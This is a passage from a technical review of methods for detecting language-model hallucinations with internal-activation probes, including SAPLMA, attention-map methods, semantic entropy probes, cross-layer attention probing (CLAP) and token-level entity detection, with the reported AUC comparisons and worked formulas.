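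The probe scores highest in every column when it reads the exact answer token, but Orgad and colleagues needed an instruction-tuned model to find that token, which adds a step and a possible source of error. Simpler detectors also improve when they focus on the exact answer. On TriviaQA, a baseline that takes the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability) among the exact answer tokens reached 0.79 for Llama and 0.75 for Mistral. The probe beat this baseline by a substantial margin for Mistral but by only 0.04 for Llama.

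The end of the answer is the easiest position to find, and attention can bring information from the whole answer there. In *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2024) found that it worked best of the positions they tried, though they did not try the exact answer. For Alpaca 7B, a version of Llama 7B trained to follow instructions, the AUC on TriviaQA was 0.85 at the end of the answer and 0.60 at the end of the question, averaged over layers. For Llama 7B itself, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.77. They labelled the TriviaQA answers with a ROUGE cut-off of 0.3, which penalises long answers. Some of Alpaca's gap may therefore reflect length rather than truth, because the last activation can carry information about the length of an answer that the model has not yet written at the end of the question.

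### Which layer, and how flexible a probe

The best layer is usually somewhere from the middle of the model onwards. Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, while the last ones prepare to output the next token, which may be only a comma. The best layer also varies with the model and the test data. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Of the five layers they tried, the 20th of 32 was best for OPT-6.7B, with an average accuracy of 71%, and the 16th was best for Llama 2 7B, with 83%. When they tested SAPLMA on sentences that OPT had written, the 28th layer did best, and they had no explanation for the change.

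The choice of layer may not matter much. Suresh and colleagues found that choosing the layer on validation data instead of using the last one raised the AUC by an average of 0.012. A probe can also combine several layers, as CLAP does.

SAPLMA is a non-linear probe. It passes the activation through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it can learn combinations of the activation's values that a weighted sum can't express. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) argues for non-linear probes, saying that linear ones don't capture the complexity of how models represent truth. But in the comparison by Suresh and colleagues, the linear probe did almost as well, with an average AUC of 0.797 over two models and three question sets, against 0.801 for the non-linear one. They suggest that the non-linear probe may need more training data.

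A linear probe is the sensible starting point. It has about 4,100 parameters for an activation of 4,096 numbers, while SAPLMA has about 1.09 million. SAPLMA's accuracy with OPT was 86% on its training statements but 71% on new topics, so some of what it had learned didn't carry over. A linear probe also gives researchers a single direction, w, so they can push activations along it and observe the effect.

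### Attention heads and attention maps

A probe can also use the output of one attention head, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Llama 7B has 1,024 heads, and each produces a vector of 128 numbers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate linear probe on every head. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded each head's output at the last token.

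Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate on validation data. Labelling every answer false would have scored about 56%, because the benchmark has more false answers than true ones. Choosing the best of 1,024 probes by their validation scores slightly overstates the winner's accuracy, but with nearly 1,200 validation pairs, luck can't explain most of the gap between 56% and 83.3%. Suresh and colleagues later found lower AUCs for heads (0.72 to 0.78 for Llama 7B on TriviaQA) than for whole layers, but they averaged over all heads, which hides the few good ones.

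Newer methods use the attention weights instead of the vectors. For each head, the weights form an attention map, a table in which row i gives the shares of attention that token i pays to itself and to each earlier token. Each row adds up to one. The map can be treated as a graph, with tokens as points and attention as weighted links between them. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations go along with bottlenecks in the flow of information through this graph. Their method, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to find such bottlenecks. Because no token attends to later ones, the eigenvalues are simply the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, one for each token i:

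eigenvalue = average attention that i receives from itself and later tokens − attention that i pays to itself

For example, if three tokens have attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first token receives 1, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.7. Its attention to itself is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The second token receives 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.35, and its attention to itself is 0.4, so its eigenvalue is −0.05. The third receives only 0.2, all from itself, so its eigenvalue is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

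LapEigvals keeps the largest Laplacian eigenvalues from every head in every layer, up to 100 per head. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives up to 102,400 numbers, which the software compresses to 512 before fitting a logistic regression. Binkowski and colleagues tested the method on three small models and six question sets, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. LapEigvals had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations, with values from 0.69 to 0.89. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.889, compared with 0.843 for the same procedure without the Laplacian.

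The other methods in that test all used attention maps too. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) compared LapEigvals with ordinary linear probes on layer outputs, using Mistral 7B. LapEigvals scored lower than the probes on all three tasks: 0.73 against 0.77 on facts about films, 0.74 against 0.77 on pronouns in sentences designed to expose gender bias, and 0.74 against 0.78 on arithmetic.

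Frasca and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, CHARM, that learns from the graph directly. It links two tokens if the attention between them exceeds 0.05 in any head. Each link carries the attention weights from all heads and layers, and each token carries its attention weights to itself. One version also adds the token's activation from a single layer. A small neural network then updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens it attends to. After several rounds, CHARM can score each token separately or average over the tokens to score the whole answer.

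The best version of CHARM beat the best activation probe on every task. For Mistral 7B, its AUC was 0.80 on films, 0.78 on pronouns and 0.81 on arithmetic, and the arithmetic figure rose to 0.82 with activations from a different layer. For Llama 2 7B, Frasca and colleagues scored individual tokens in answers drawn from documents and in news summaries. CHARM reached 0.75 on both, while the best activation probes reached 0.73 on the answers and 0.71 on the summaries.

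However, neither version of CHARM won on every task. On documents and summaries, it did better with attention alone and fell slightly behind activation probes when it also used activations. On pronouns and arithmetic, it won only with activations, and on films both versions won. This pattern makes sense, because only the document and summary tasks gave the model a source text to attend to. Users therefore have to know which kind of hallucination they are looking for before they choose a version.

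### What each layer adds

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how each layer changes the residual stream. Like ReDeEP, it relies on the balance between attention and the feed-forward step, a balance that might differ when the model hallucinates. Comparing the sizes of the two steps' outputs is unreliable because the feed-forward step may only reinforce what attention has just added.

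For each token and layer, the method instead compares two sets of shares over the tokens in the context. One set, P, is the attention paid to each context token, averaged over heads. The other, Q, comes from how far the layer's total update points in the direction of each context token's vector. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

ICR = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the tokens. Suppose the context has two tokens, with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then M = (0.7, 0.3), and the score is 0.15 with base-2 logarithms. If P and Q were equal, the score would be 0. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention is driving the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward step is driving it. This inference is indirect because the score uses only the total update.

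The ICR Probe averages the scores over all tokens, which leaves one number per layer, or 42 for Gemma 2 9B. A neural network with under 16,000 parameters turns these into a probability. SAPLMA's layer sizes imply roughly 1.1 million parameters, although Zhang and colleagues give 110,000 in their comparison. A plain linear probe on one layer is smaller than either.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ICR Probe on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B with four question sets. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, was the highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and averaged 0.025 above SAPLMA's. SAPLMA scored higher on TriviaQA for both Qwen (0.82 against 0.77) and Llama (0.77 against 0.73). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention shares with equal ones, the AUC on Gemma fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the signal came from the direction of the updates rather than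 their agreement with attention. The comparison left out a linear probe on the exact answer token, the strongest position in tests by Orgad and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much the ICR Probe's added complexity improves detection.

### Predicting how much answers would vary

All the probes described so far learn from answers labelled right or wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy. Computing semantic entropy directly requires sampling several extra answers to each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that needs 41% fewer samples on average, but a semantic entropy probe needs no extra answers once it is trained.

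To make the training data, the software records an activation from the model's greedy answer to each question, then computes the semantic entropy of ten more answers sampled at a temperature of 1. It splits the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, using the cut-off that keeps the entropy values within each group as close together as possible. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict a question's group from the activation. Once trained, it needs only the activation from a single answer.

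Training a probe to predict semantic entropy doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can use any collection of questions, although testing the probe still requires labelled mistakes. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats every time, because semantic entropy misses them too. A probe trained on correctness might learn from such errors.

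Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did almost as well before the model had written any of its answer. On familiar tasks, they detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correctness, scoring on average between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy worked better than either kind of probe.

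Kossen and colleagues also reported that semantic entropy probes had a clear advantage on unfamiliar tasks. But when Zhang and colleagues applied semantic entropy probes and SAPLMA to new question sets, the semantic entropy probes lost slightly more accuracy.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe with a high AUC decodes information related to correctness from the model's activations, which differ in some regular way between right and wrong answers. That information may not be about truth, and the model may not use it.

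On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Kossen and colleagues noticed that their probes predicted semantic entropy very well for Llama 2 7B, even from early layers. The probes probably only had to recognise yes–no questions, which are common in BioASQ and tend to have low entropy because their sampled answers can have only a few different meanings.

Some controls can rule out the simplest explanations for a probe's accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on the output of BERT, an older and smaller language model. The classifier's accuracy on new topics was 54%, compared with 71% for SAPLMA on OPT. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training statements fell from 86% to 62.5%, so SAPLMA could not simply have memorised its training data. Neither control identifies what the probe detected.

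Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, investigated this more directly, with 12 open models and four question sets. They blocked attention to the key words of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe used. This changed the probe's classification of some answers but hardly changed its probability for others. They then removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. For the answers that blocking had hardly affected, the probe's output still changed very little.

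For that group, the probe relies on the answer alone. Unless the answer repeats the question, the probe can't be checking whether it fits the question, and may be responding to how plausible the answer looks. These answers tended to be about less well-known subjects and were more often wrong. This is a problem for users, who most need a detector on obscure subjects.

Blocking attention in this way shows what the probe depends on, but to find out what the model depends on, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of the most informative heads in the "true" direction while the model was writing, which raised Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is good evidence that these directions can affect what a model writes, though weaker evidence that the model uses them without the intervention, because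 shifting the outputs may produce activations that would never arise naturally.

Many researchers nevertheless describe such results as evidence that a model "knows" when it is wrong. Azaria and Mitchell reason that a model needs some notion of truth to predict what comes next, since a false claim such as "the sun orbits the Earth" is often followed by a correction. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments tested only whether a classifier could decode truth. Li and colleagues point out that probes on Llama 7B were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. However, the probe only has to label a finished answer true or false, while the model has to write a true one, which is a task of different difficulty. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* questions whether language models have beliefs at all.

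If yes–no questions or implausible names reliably go with right or wrong answers, a probe can use that pattern to detect errors, whether or not the model uses it. The probe becomes less reliable when the pattern changes, for instance when users ask about a new subject or negate a statement, because it keeps applying the old pattern.

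## Cross-layer attention probing, step by step

The best layer to probe varies with the model and the task, and a probe on one layer doesn't use what the others compute. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAP, which avoids the need to choose a layer. It takes every layer as input and learns how much weight to give each.

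CLAP takes as input the residual stream as it leaves each layer, which is also what an ordinary linear probe uses. The attention in its name belongs to the probe, a small transformer that Suresh and colleagues train from scratch. This attention carries information between layers for one token, whereas a language model's attention carries it between tokens within one layer. Unlike CLAP, some detectors, such as CHARM by Frasca and colleagues, use the language model's own attention weights.

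### From 32 activations to one score

For Llama 7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, CLAP works as follows:

1. When the model reaches the last token of its answer, record the output of every layer at that token. This gives 32 vectors.
2. Multiply each vector by a learned matrix that reduces it to 128 numbers.
3. Arrange the 32 short vectors in the order of the layers, and put one more learned vector of 128 numbers in front of them. This extra vector is the summary token (papers call it a CLS token).
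4. Run the 33 vectors through one or two transformer layers, called encoder layers, in which each vector can draw on all the others.
5. Apply a logistic regression to the summary token's final vector, to get the probability of a hallucination.

The fourth step is where CLAP differs from simpler probes. The encoder layer computes a query vector q from the summary token, and a key vector k and a value vector v from each of the 32 others. The attention that the summary token pays to layer l is:

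weight of layer l = exp(q·k_l ÷ √d) ÷ Σ exp(q·k_j ÷ √d)

Here d is the number of entries in q, and the sum runs over all the vectors j. Suppose there were only three layers, with q·k ÷ √d equal to 2, 1 and 0. If we ignore the summary token's attention to itself, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The encoder layer multiplies each layer's value vector by its weight and adds the results to the summary token. It then applies a feed-forward step like the one in a language model.

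The summary token starts out the same for every answer, but the keys depend on the activations, so the weights can change from one answer to the next. Unlike a probe that multiplies each layer by fixed weights, CLAP could in principle rely on layer 14 for a question about dates and on layer 25 for a question about films.

Attention alone does not use the order of its inputs, so each vector also needs a marker for the layer it came from. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) ran the official code and report that it adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each position. They also describe an extra training objective that pulls together the vectors of answers with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The CLAP paper mentions only the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier.

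### How big the probe is

In the second step, all 32 layers share one matrix of 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights. A separate matrix for each layer would take 16.8 million weights. Sharing is reasonable because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a given position in the vector should mean roughly the same thing in every layer. Most of the other weights are in the encoder layers. Suresh and colleagues count 862,000 weights with one encoder layer and about 1.1 million with two. The two-layer version is about the size of SAPLMA and about 270 times the size of a linear probe on one layer.

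Suresh and colleagues also write that CLAP has only 15,000 parameters for a language model with 2 billion, which can't be right. The vectors in Gemma 2B have 2,048 numbers, so the shared matrix alone has 262,144 weights. Elsewhere in the published version, they give CLAP's size as 930,000 parameters for the same language model.

Despite its size, CLAP adds little computation. By the paper's estimate, one prediction takes 40.3 million arithmetic operations, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe. But a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to produce a single token, so CLAP adds only about 0.3% to the computation for one token.

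### Training on several answers to each question

A probe trained on one greedy answer per question can do well just by recognising hard questions. That doesn't help when the software has to choose between two different answers a model gave to the same question. Suresh and colleagues call this task fine-grained detection, and they train CLAP for it by adding sampled answers to the training data.

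For each question, they sampled eight or ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They labeled each answer separately. If the model answers Canberra in one sample and Sydney in another, the question is the same but the labels differ, so the probe has to use the parts of the activations that depend on the answer.

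Training updates the probe's weights after each batch of 128 answers. All the answers to one question go into the same batch, probably so that each update mostly reflects the differences between right and wrong answers. Features shared by a right and a wrong answer push the weights in opposite directions, and these pushes largely cancel out within one batch. With random batches, the right answer may affect one update and the wrong answer a much later one.

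Grouping made a large difference for some models. On sampled answers from Llama 7B, CLAP's average AUC was 0.813 with random batches and 0.899 with grouped ones. For Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, grouping raised it by 0.005 or less. The linear probe gained just as much, so the rule isn't specific to CLAP. On TriviaQA with Llama 7B, the linear probe's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.900.

A gain of 0.16 is suspiciously large for a linear probe. A logistic regression has one best fit to a given set of data, regardless of the order of the answers in training. The gap therefore suggests that training with random batches ended well short of the best fit, and that a longer run or better settings might have closed much of the gap.

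### The experiment

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 7B, Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B, Gemma 2B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and StrategyQA. StrategyQA has yes–no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether hamsters provide food for any animals. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers used 5,000 questions for training and 1,800 for testing from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and 1,832 for training and 458 for testing from StrategyQA.

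For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the labels came from ROUGE with a cut-off of 0.3, which penalises long answers. This may explain why 85% of Vicuna's greedy answers to TriviaQA count as hallucinations, compared with 43% for Llama 7B, the model Vicuna is built on. For StrategyQA, a program compared the final yes or no with the correct answer. Refusals count as hallucinations throughout, but they were rare. Phrases such as "don't know" or "cannot" occurred in under 1.5% of the greedy test answers for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

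The researchers left out Natural Questions for Llama 3.1 because more than 95% of the model's answers counted as wrong. The table gives AUCs on greedy answers for detectors trained on greedy answers, averaged over the question sets.

| Model | Entropy of the output | Best attention head | Linear probe, last layer | Non-linear probe, last layer | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
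| Alpaca 7B | 0.786 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.666 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beat the linear probe for every model, but by only 0.013 on average. It was ahead in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, tied in one and behind in three: TriviaQA for Alpaca, and both TriviaQA and Natural Questions for Vicuna.

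The last layer is also a weak choice for the comparison. When Lee and colleagues tested linear probes on other models and data sets, probes on the middle layer beat those on the last by 0.023 on average, more than CLAP's lead. A linear probe on a well-chosen layer might therefore have matched CLAP here.

For two of the five models, a simpler method did better than CLAP. For Gemma 2B, a linear probe on one attention head did better on average. It scored about 0.02 higher than CLAP on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and about 0.02 lower on StrategyQA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was the entropy of the output, which needs no training.

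In the published version, Suresh and colleagues added SelfCheckGPT to the comparison, using 3 to 10 samples. Its average AUC was only 0.54 to 0.60. But most of these answers are short, and Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for long passages, so this is not a strong test of how well sampling can detect hallucinations.

Training on sampled answers mattered most when the test answers were sampled too. For Llama 7B, CLAP's average AUC on sampled answers was 0.743 after training on greedy answers alone, well below plain entropy's 0.843. With sampled answers in the training data, it rose to 0.899, and the linear probe reached 0.888. Across the five models, CLAP's AUC averaged 0.016 higher than the linear probe's. These AUCs compare answers to different questions as well as answers to the same one, so a detector can get part of its score by separating easy questions from hard ones.

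### The odd results on StrategyQA

For Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, CLAP's AUC was 0.500, the same as guessing. Adding sampled answers to the training data changed it to 0.497. The linear probe scored 0.489 and entropy 0.560. On the same questions, CLAP scored 0.842 for both Alpaca and Vicuna.

The error rates may explain this. Guessing yes or no at random would be wrong about half the time. Alpaca and Vicuna were wrong on 57% of the questions, so some of their answers probably never reached a clear yes or no, which also counts as a hallucination. Answers that ramble or break off are much easier to detect than neat arguments with false conclusions. Llama 3.1 was wrong on only 27%, and presumably more of its errors were neat arguments.

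Llama 7B fits the same pattern. Its greedy answers were wrong 40% of the time, and CLAP's AUC on them was 0.657. Its sampled answers were wrong 67% of the time, far more often than guesses would be, and CLAP's AUC on those was 0.864. In these cases, CLAP may have been detecting broken answers rather than false ones. If so, the highest StrategyQA scores are weak evidence of how well it would do on a current model, since current models rarely leave sentences unfinished.

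### Whether the attention earns its place

Suresh and colleagues also tested a version of the probe without attention. It reduces each layer to 128 numbers in the same way, joins the 32 vectors into one of 4,096 numbers, and applies a linear classifier. For Llama 7B, this version had an AUC of 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions. CLAP with two encoder layers has about twice as many weights and had AUCs of 0.820 and 0.866.

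A linear projection followed by a linear classifier is still linear. If P is the shared matrix and a_l holds the classifier's weights for layer l, then:

score = Σ a_l·(P h_l) = Σ (Pᵀa_l)·h_l

The version without attention is therefore a linear probe on all the layers together, with one fixed set of weights per layer. Its results indicate that varying the weights from answer to answer did not help on familiar questions. A cruder way of combining the layers, keeping only the largest value at each position across them, lowered the AUC on TriviaQA to 0.774.

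The number of dimensions made little difference. On validation data for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, reducing the activations to 128 numbers worked as well as keeping all 4,096. On StrategyQA, the full vectors did slightly better with two encoder layers, scoring 0.667 against 0.645. The researchers' main argument for attention is that CLAP does better on unfamiliar data, which section 8 examines.

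Lee and colleagues compared CLAP with stronger linear baselines on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets in which people or other models had written the true and false answers. The AUCs are averages over the nine pairs of model and data set.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of linear probes on all layers | 0.944 |
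| Linear probe, best layer | 0.952 |
| Average of linear probes on the five best layers | 0.954 |

CLAP again beat a linear probe on the last layer by about 0.01, but it lost to one on the middle layer, which needs no search. Lee and colleagues attribute the strength of linear probes to the signal being mostly a difference between the average activation for true answers and the average for false ones. A score based on that direction had an AUC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) similarly found that the AUCs of linear and non-linear probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and data set.

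However, the comparison by Lee and colleagues is not entirely fair to CLAP, which was designed for answers that the model itself has just written. CLAP was also trained on less data, two-thirds of the examples against four-fifths for the linear probes. Lee and colleagues had carefully tuned the linear probes' penalty on large weights. This tuning matters a lot, and in a separate test it raised the AUC of a probe on the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957.

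High scores on ready-made answers may also come from their wording. One of the three data sets comes from HaluEval, on which *PARALLAX* found that a baseline using only a text embedding (a vector that represents the text's meaning) outscored a detector based on the model's layers. Lee and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, but not wording in general. Their results are good evidence that CLAP's design has no general advantage, but weaker evidence about how CLAP ranks on a model's own answers.

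### Five designs on one model

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for attention in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They had Llama 2 7B answer questions about short passages from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. They used Mistral 7B to judge whether the passage supported each answer, so the probes had to detect unsupported answers rather than false ones.

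The researchers recorded the activations of all 32 layers at up to 96 tokens per answer and trained five probes on them. The table gives each probe's AUC on 5,000 test answers and the time it took per answer.

| How the probe combines the activations | AUC | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all layers and tokens, then applies a small network | 0.744 | 1.3 |
| Averages the tokens, scores each layer separately and adds up the scores | 0.807 | 1.6 |
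| Attention across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 | 4.8 |
| Attention among all 3,072 layer–token pairs at once | 0.849 | 6.7 |
| Attention across tokens within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 | 3.6 |

All three probes with attention beat both probes without it. The best one led by 0.05, much more than CLAP's lead over a linear probe. The order of the top two is uncertain because it reversed in five-fold cross-validation on the training data.

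But these probes use attention across tokens as well as across layers, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. CLAP uses a single token, so only attention across layers bears on its design. The probe that begins with attention across layers, the step most like CLAP, did worst of the three. Much of the gain may therefore have come from attention across tokens. A direct test would keep one kind of attention and remove the other. It would also include CLAP and a linear probe on one good layer, neither of which Salehmohamed and colleagues tested.

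The two probes without attention may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers padded answers shorter than 96 tokens with zeros. If the zeros count in the average, as the formulas imply, the average for a ten-token answer is about a tenth of what it should be.

Other results also suggest that the tokens matter. Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with probes that use attention over the last 20 tokens of the answer. On TriviaQA with Gemma 2B, the best such probe on a single layer had an AUC of 0.777, slightly above CLAP's 0.763. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), attention probes beat linear ones in most comparisons on a different task, predicting a hallucination before the model starts to answer. That study also found the relevant information spread over many layers, which is a reason to combine layers,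 although averaging linear probes also combines them.

For familiar questions, a linear probe on a single layer chosen with validation data is the better starting point, and an average over several good layers is the next step. CLAP's attention across layers has not yet shown a clear gain over either method.

### Detect, retry, abstain

The most practical part of the work on CLAP is a procedure for using its results. The software generates a greedy answer, and CLAP scores it. If CLAP flags the answer, the software generates another by a different method, and CLAP scores that too. If CLAP flags both, the software gives no answer.

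For the second attempt, Suresh and colleagues mainly used DoLa, a method that compares token probabilities at the last layer with those at earlier layers and favours tokens whose probability has risen. They chose the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1 on validation data. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting hallucinations and one for detecting correct answers.

They tested the procedure on Llama 7B, Alpaca and Vicuna with TriviaQA and StrategyQA. On average, 42.1% of the greedy answers were correct. If the software declined to answer whenever CLAP flagged the greedy answer, it declined 51.5% of the questions, and 67.6% of the remaining answers were correct. With a second attempt, it declined 27.0%, and 65.7% of the remaining answers were correct.

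The percentages are easier to compare as outcomes per 100 questions, averaged over the six combinations of model and question set.

| Procedure | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the greedy answer | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Always use DoLa | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Use DoLa if CLAP flags the greedy answer | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Decline if CLAP flags the greedy answer | 33 | 15 | 52 |
| Try DoLa if flagged, then decline if flagged again | 48 | 25 | 27 |

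Compared with declining at once, the second attempt adds about 15 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. If declining does no good or harm, the second attempt is worth making as long as a wrong answer does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true for a quiz app, but a service that answers questions about drug doses should decline at once.

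The figures also show that, at this threshold, CLAP flagged about 43 of the 58 wrong greedy answers and 9 of the 42 correct ones, a recall of 74% and a false positive rate of 21%. Precision is 83%, mainly because the models were wrong so often. With the same recall and false positive rate on a model that is wrong 10% of the time, only about 28% of the flags would be right.

The results depend heavily on how the second answer is generated. DoLa alone raised Alpaca's accuracy on StrategyQA from 43.4% to 60.5%, so CLAP had better answers to choose from. On TriviaQA, DoLa made Llama 7B less accurate, and using it only for flagged answers still lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 56.3%.

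Suresh and colleagues also tried an ordinary sampled answer as the second attempt, which is simpler because it doesn't change how the model generates text. The share of declined questions fell from 51.5% to 38.3%, and they describe the gains as similar to those with DoLa. But per 100 questions, the second attempt added between five and six correct answers and nearly eight wrong ones, which for most purposes is worse than declining at once.

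The procedure also works with a linear probe on the last layer instead of CLAP. With DoLa used for the second attempt, 67.8% of the answers Llama 7B gave were correct with the linear probe, compared with 69.5% with CLAP. The software declined about the same share of questions in both cases, 16.4% and 16.8%. For Alpaca, accuracy was almost identical, at 66.6% and 66.7%, but the software declined slightly more often with the linear probe, 33.1% of the time compared with 30.2%. Someone who already has a good linear probe can get most of the benefit without switching to CLAP.

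### One verdict, after the last token

CLAP scores a finished answer, because its input is the set of activations at the last token. It therefore can't do streaming detection.

Checking an answer with a probe takes almost no time. In the tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues, Llama 2 7B took 4.33 seconds on average to write an answer, and even the slowest of the five probes added less than 7 milliseconds, or about 0.15%. A second attempt takes far longer because the model has to write another answer. If CLAP flags half of the first answers and each second attempt takes as long as the first, the average wait grows by about half.

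Running CLAP at every token would take little compute, but its training data contains only activations from the ends of answers, so its scores may not be meaningful in the middle of a sentence. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest that probes like theirs could flag hallucinations during generation, although their experiments scored only complete answers. The official code for CLAP, which itsmemala published as *Cross Layer Attention Probing*, has an option to use the last token of the question instead, but then every answer to a question gets the same score.

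A single score for the whole answer also doesn't show where the error is. If a model writes a 300-word biography with one invented date, CLAP can at best flag the biography, and the user still has to find the date.

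## Flagging invented names, dates and citations during generation

A detector needs to score every token to locate a single invented date in a biography, and training it requires equally fine-grained labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) got these by labelling entities such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. Their probe scores each token as the model generates the text.

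### Labelling entities instead of claims

Older fact-checkers for long answers split the text into claims and search for evidence on each. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", when the correct year is 1911. A claim-based checker runs only after the sentence ends. It then rewrites part of the sentence, perhaps as "Curie won the 1912 chemistry prize", which no longer lines up with the answer's tokens. The entity "1912" appears verbatim in the answer, so each of its tokens can carry the label "hallucination", and a probe can score each one as soon as the model has processed it. *HalluEntity* had already labelled entities this way, but only in 157 biographies.

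Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote LongFact++, a set ten times as large that adds biographies, landmark court cases and requests for citations. The prompts ask for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent some.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in each answer and used web search to label them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinations. An entity also has to fit its context, so a real year attached to the wrong event counts as a hallucination. Half of the entities are at most five tokens long.

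These labels contain a fair number of errors. A person who researched 50 entities independently agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to 92%. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out. It never picked out the other 175, and errors missed this way look like correct text in the training data.

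### Finding the token that carries the error

The probe is the logistic regression from section 3, applied here to give each token a score p. It uses the activation from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, such as the 76th of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The model computes a token's activation only in the pass that produces the next token, so a flag arrives one token late unless the software holds back the newest token.

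The usual loss for such a classifier is −log p for a token labelled as a hallucination and −log(1 − p) for any other, where p is the probe's score for that token. This loss works badly when an entity is longer than the error in it. Suppose Claude labels "born in 2002" a hallucination because the year should be 2001, and the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are close to ideal, since only the last token is wrong, but the loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, and training would push up the scores of the correct tokens.

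Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-maximum loss, which uses only the highest score in the entity. Here it is −log 0.9, or 0.11, so training leaves the probe almost unchanged. If the entity were correct, the same scores would give a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30, and training would push the highest score down. A false entity thus needs at least one high score, while a correct one needs low scores throughout. The full loss is:

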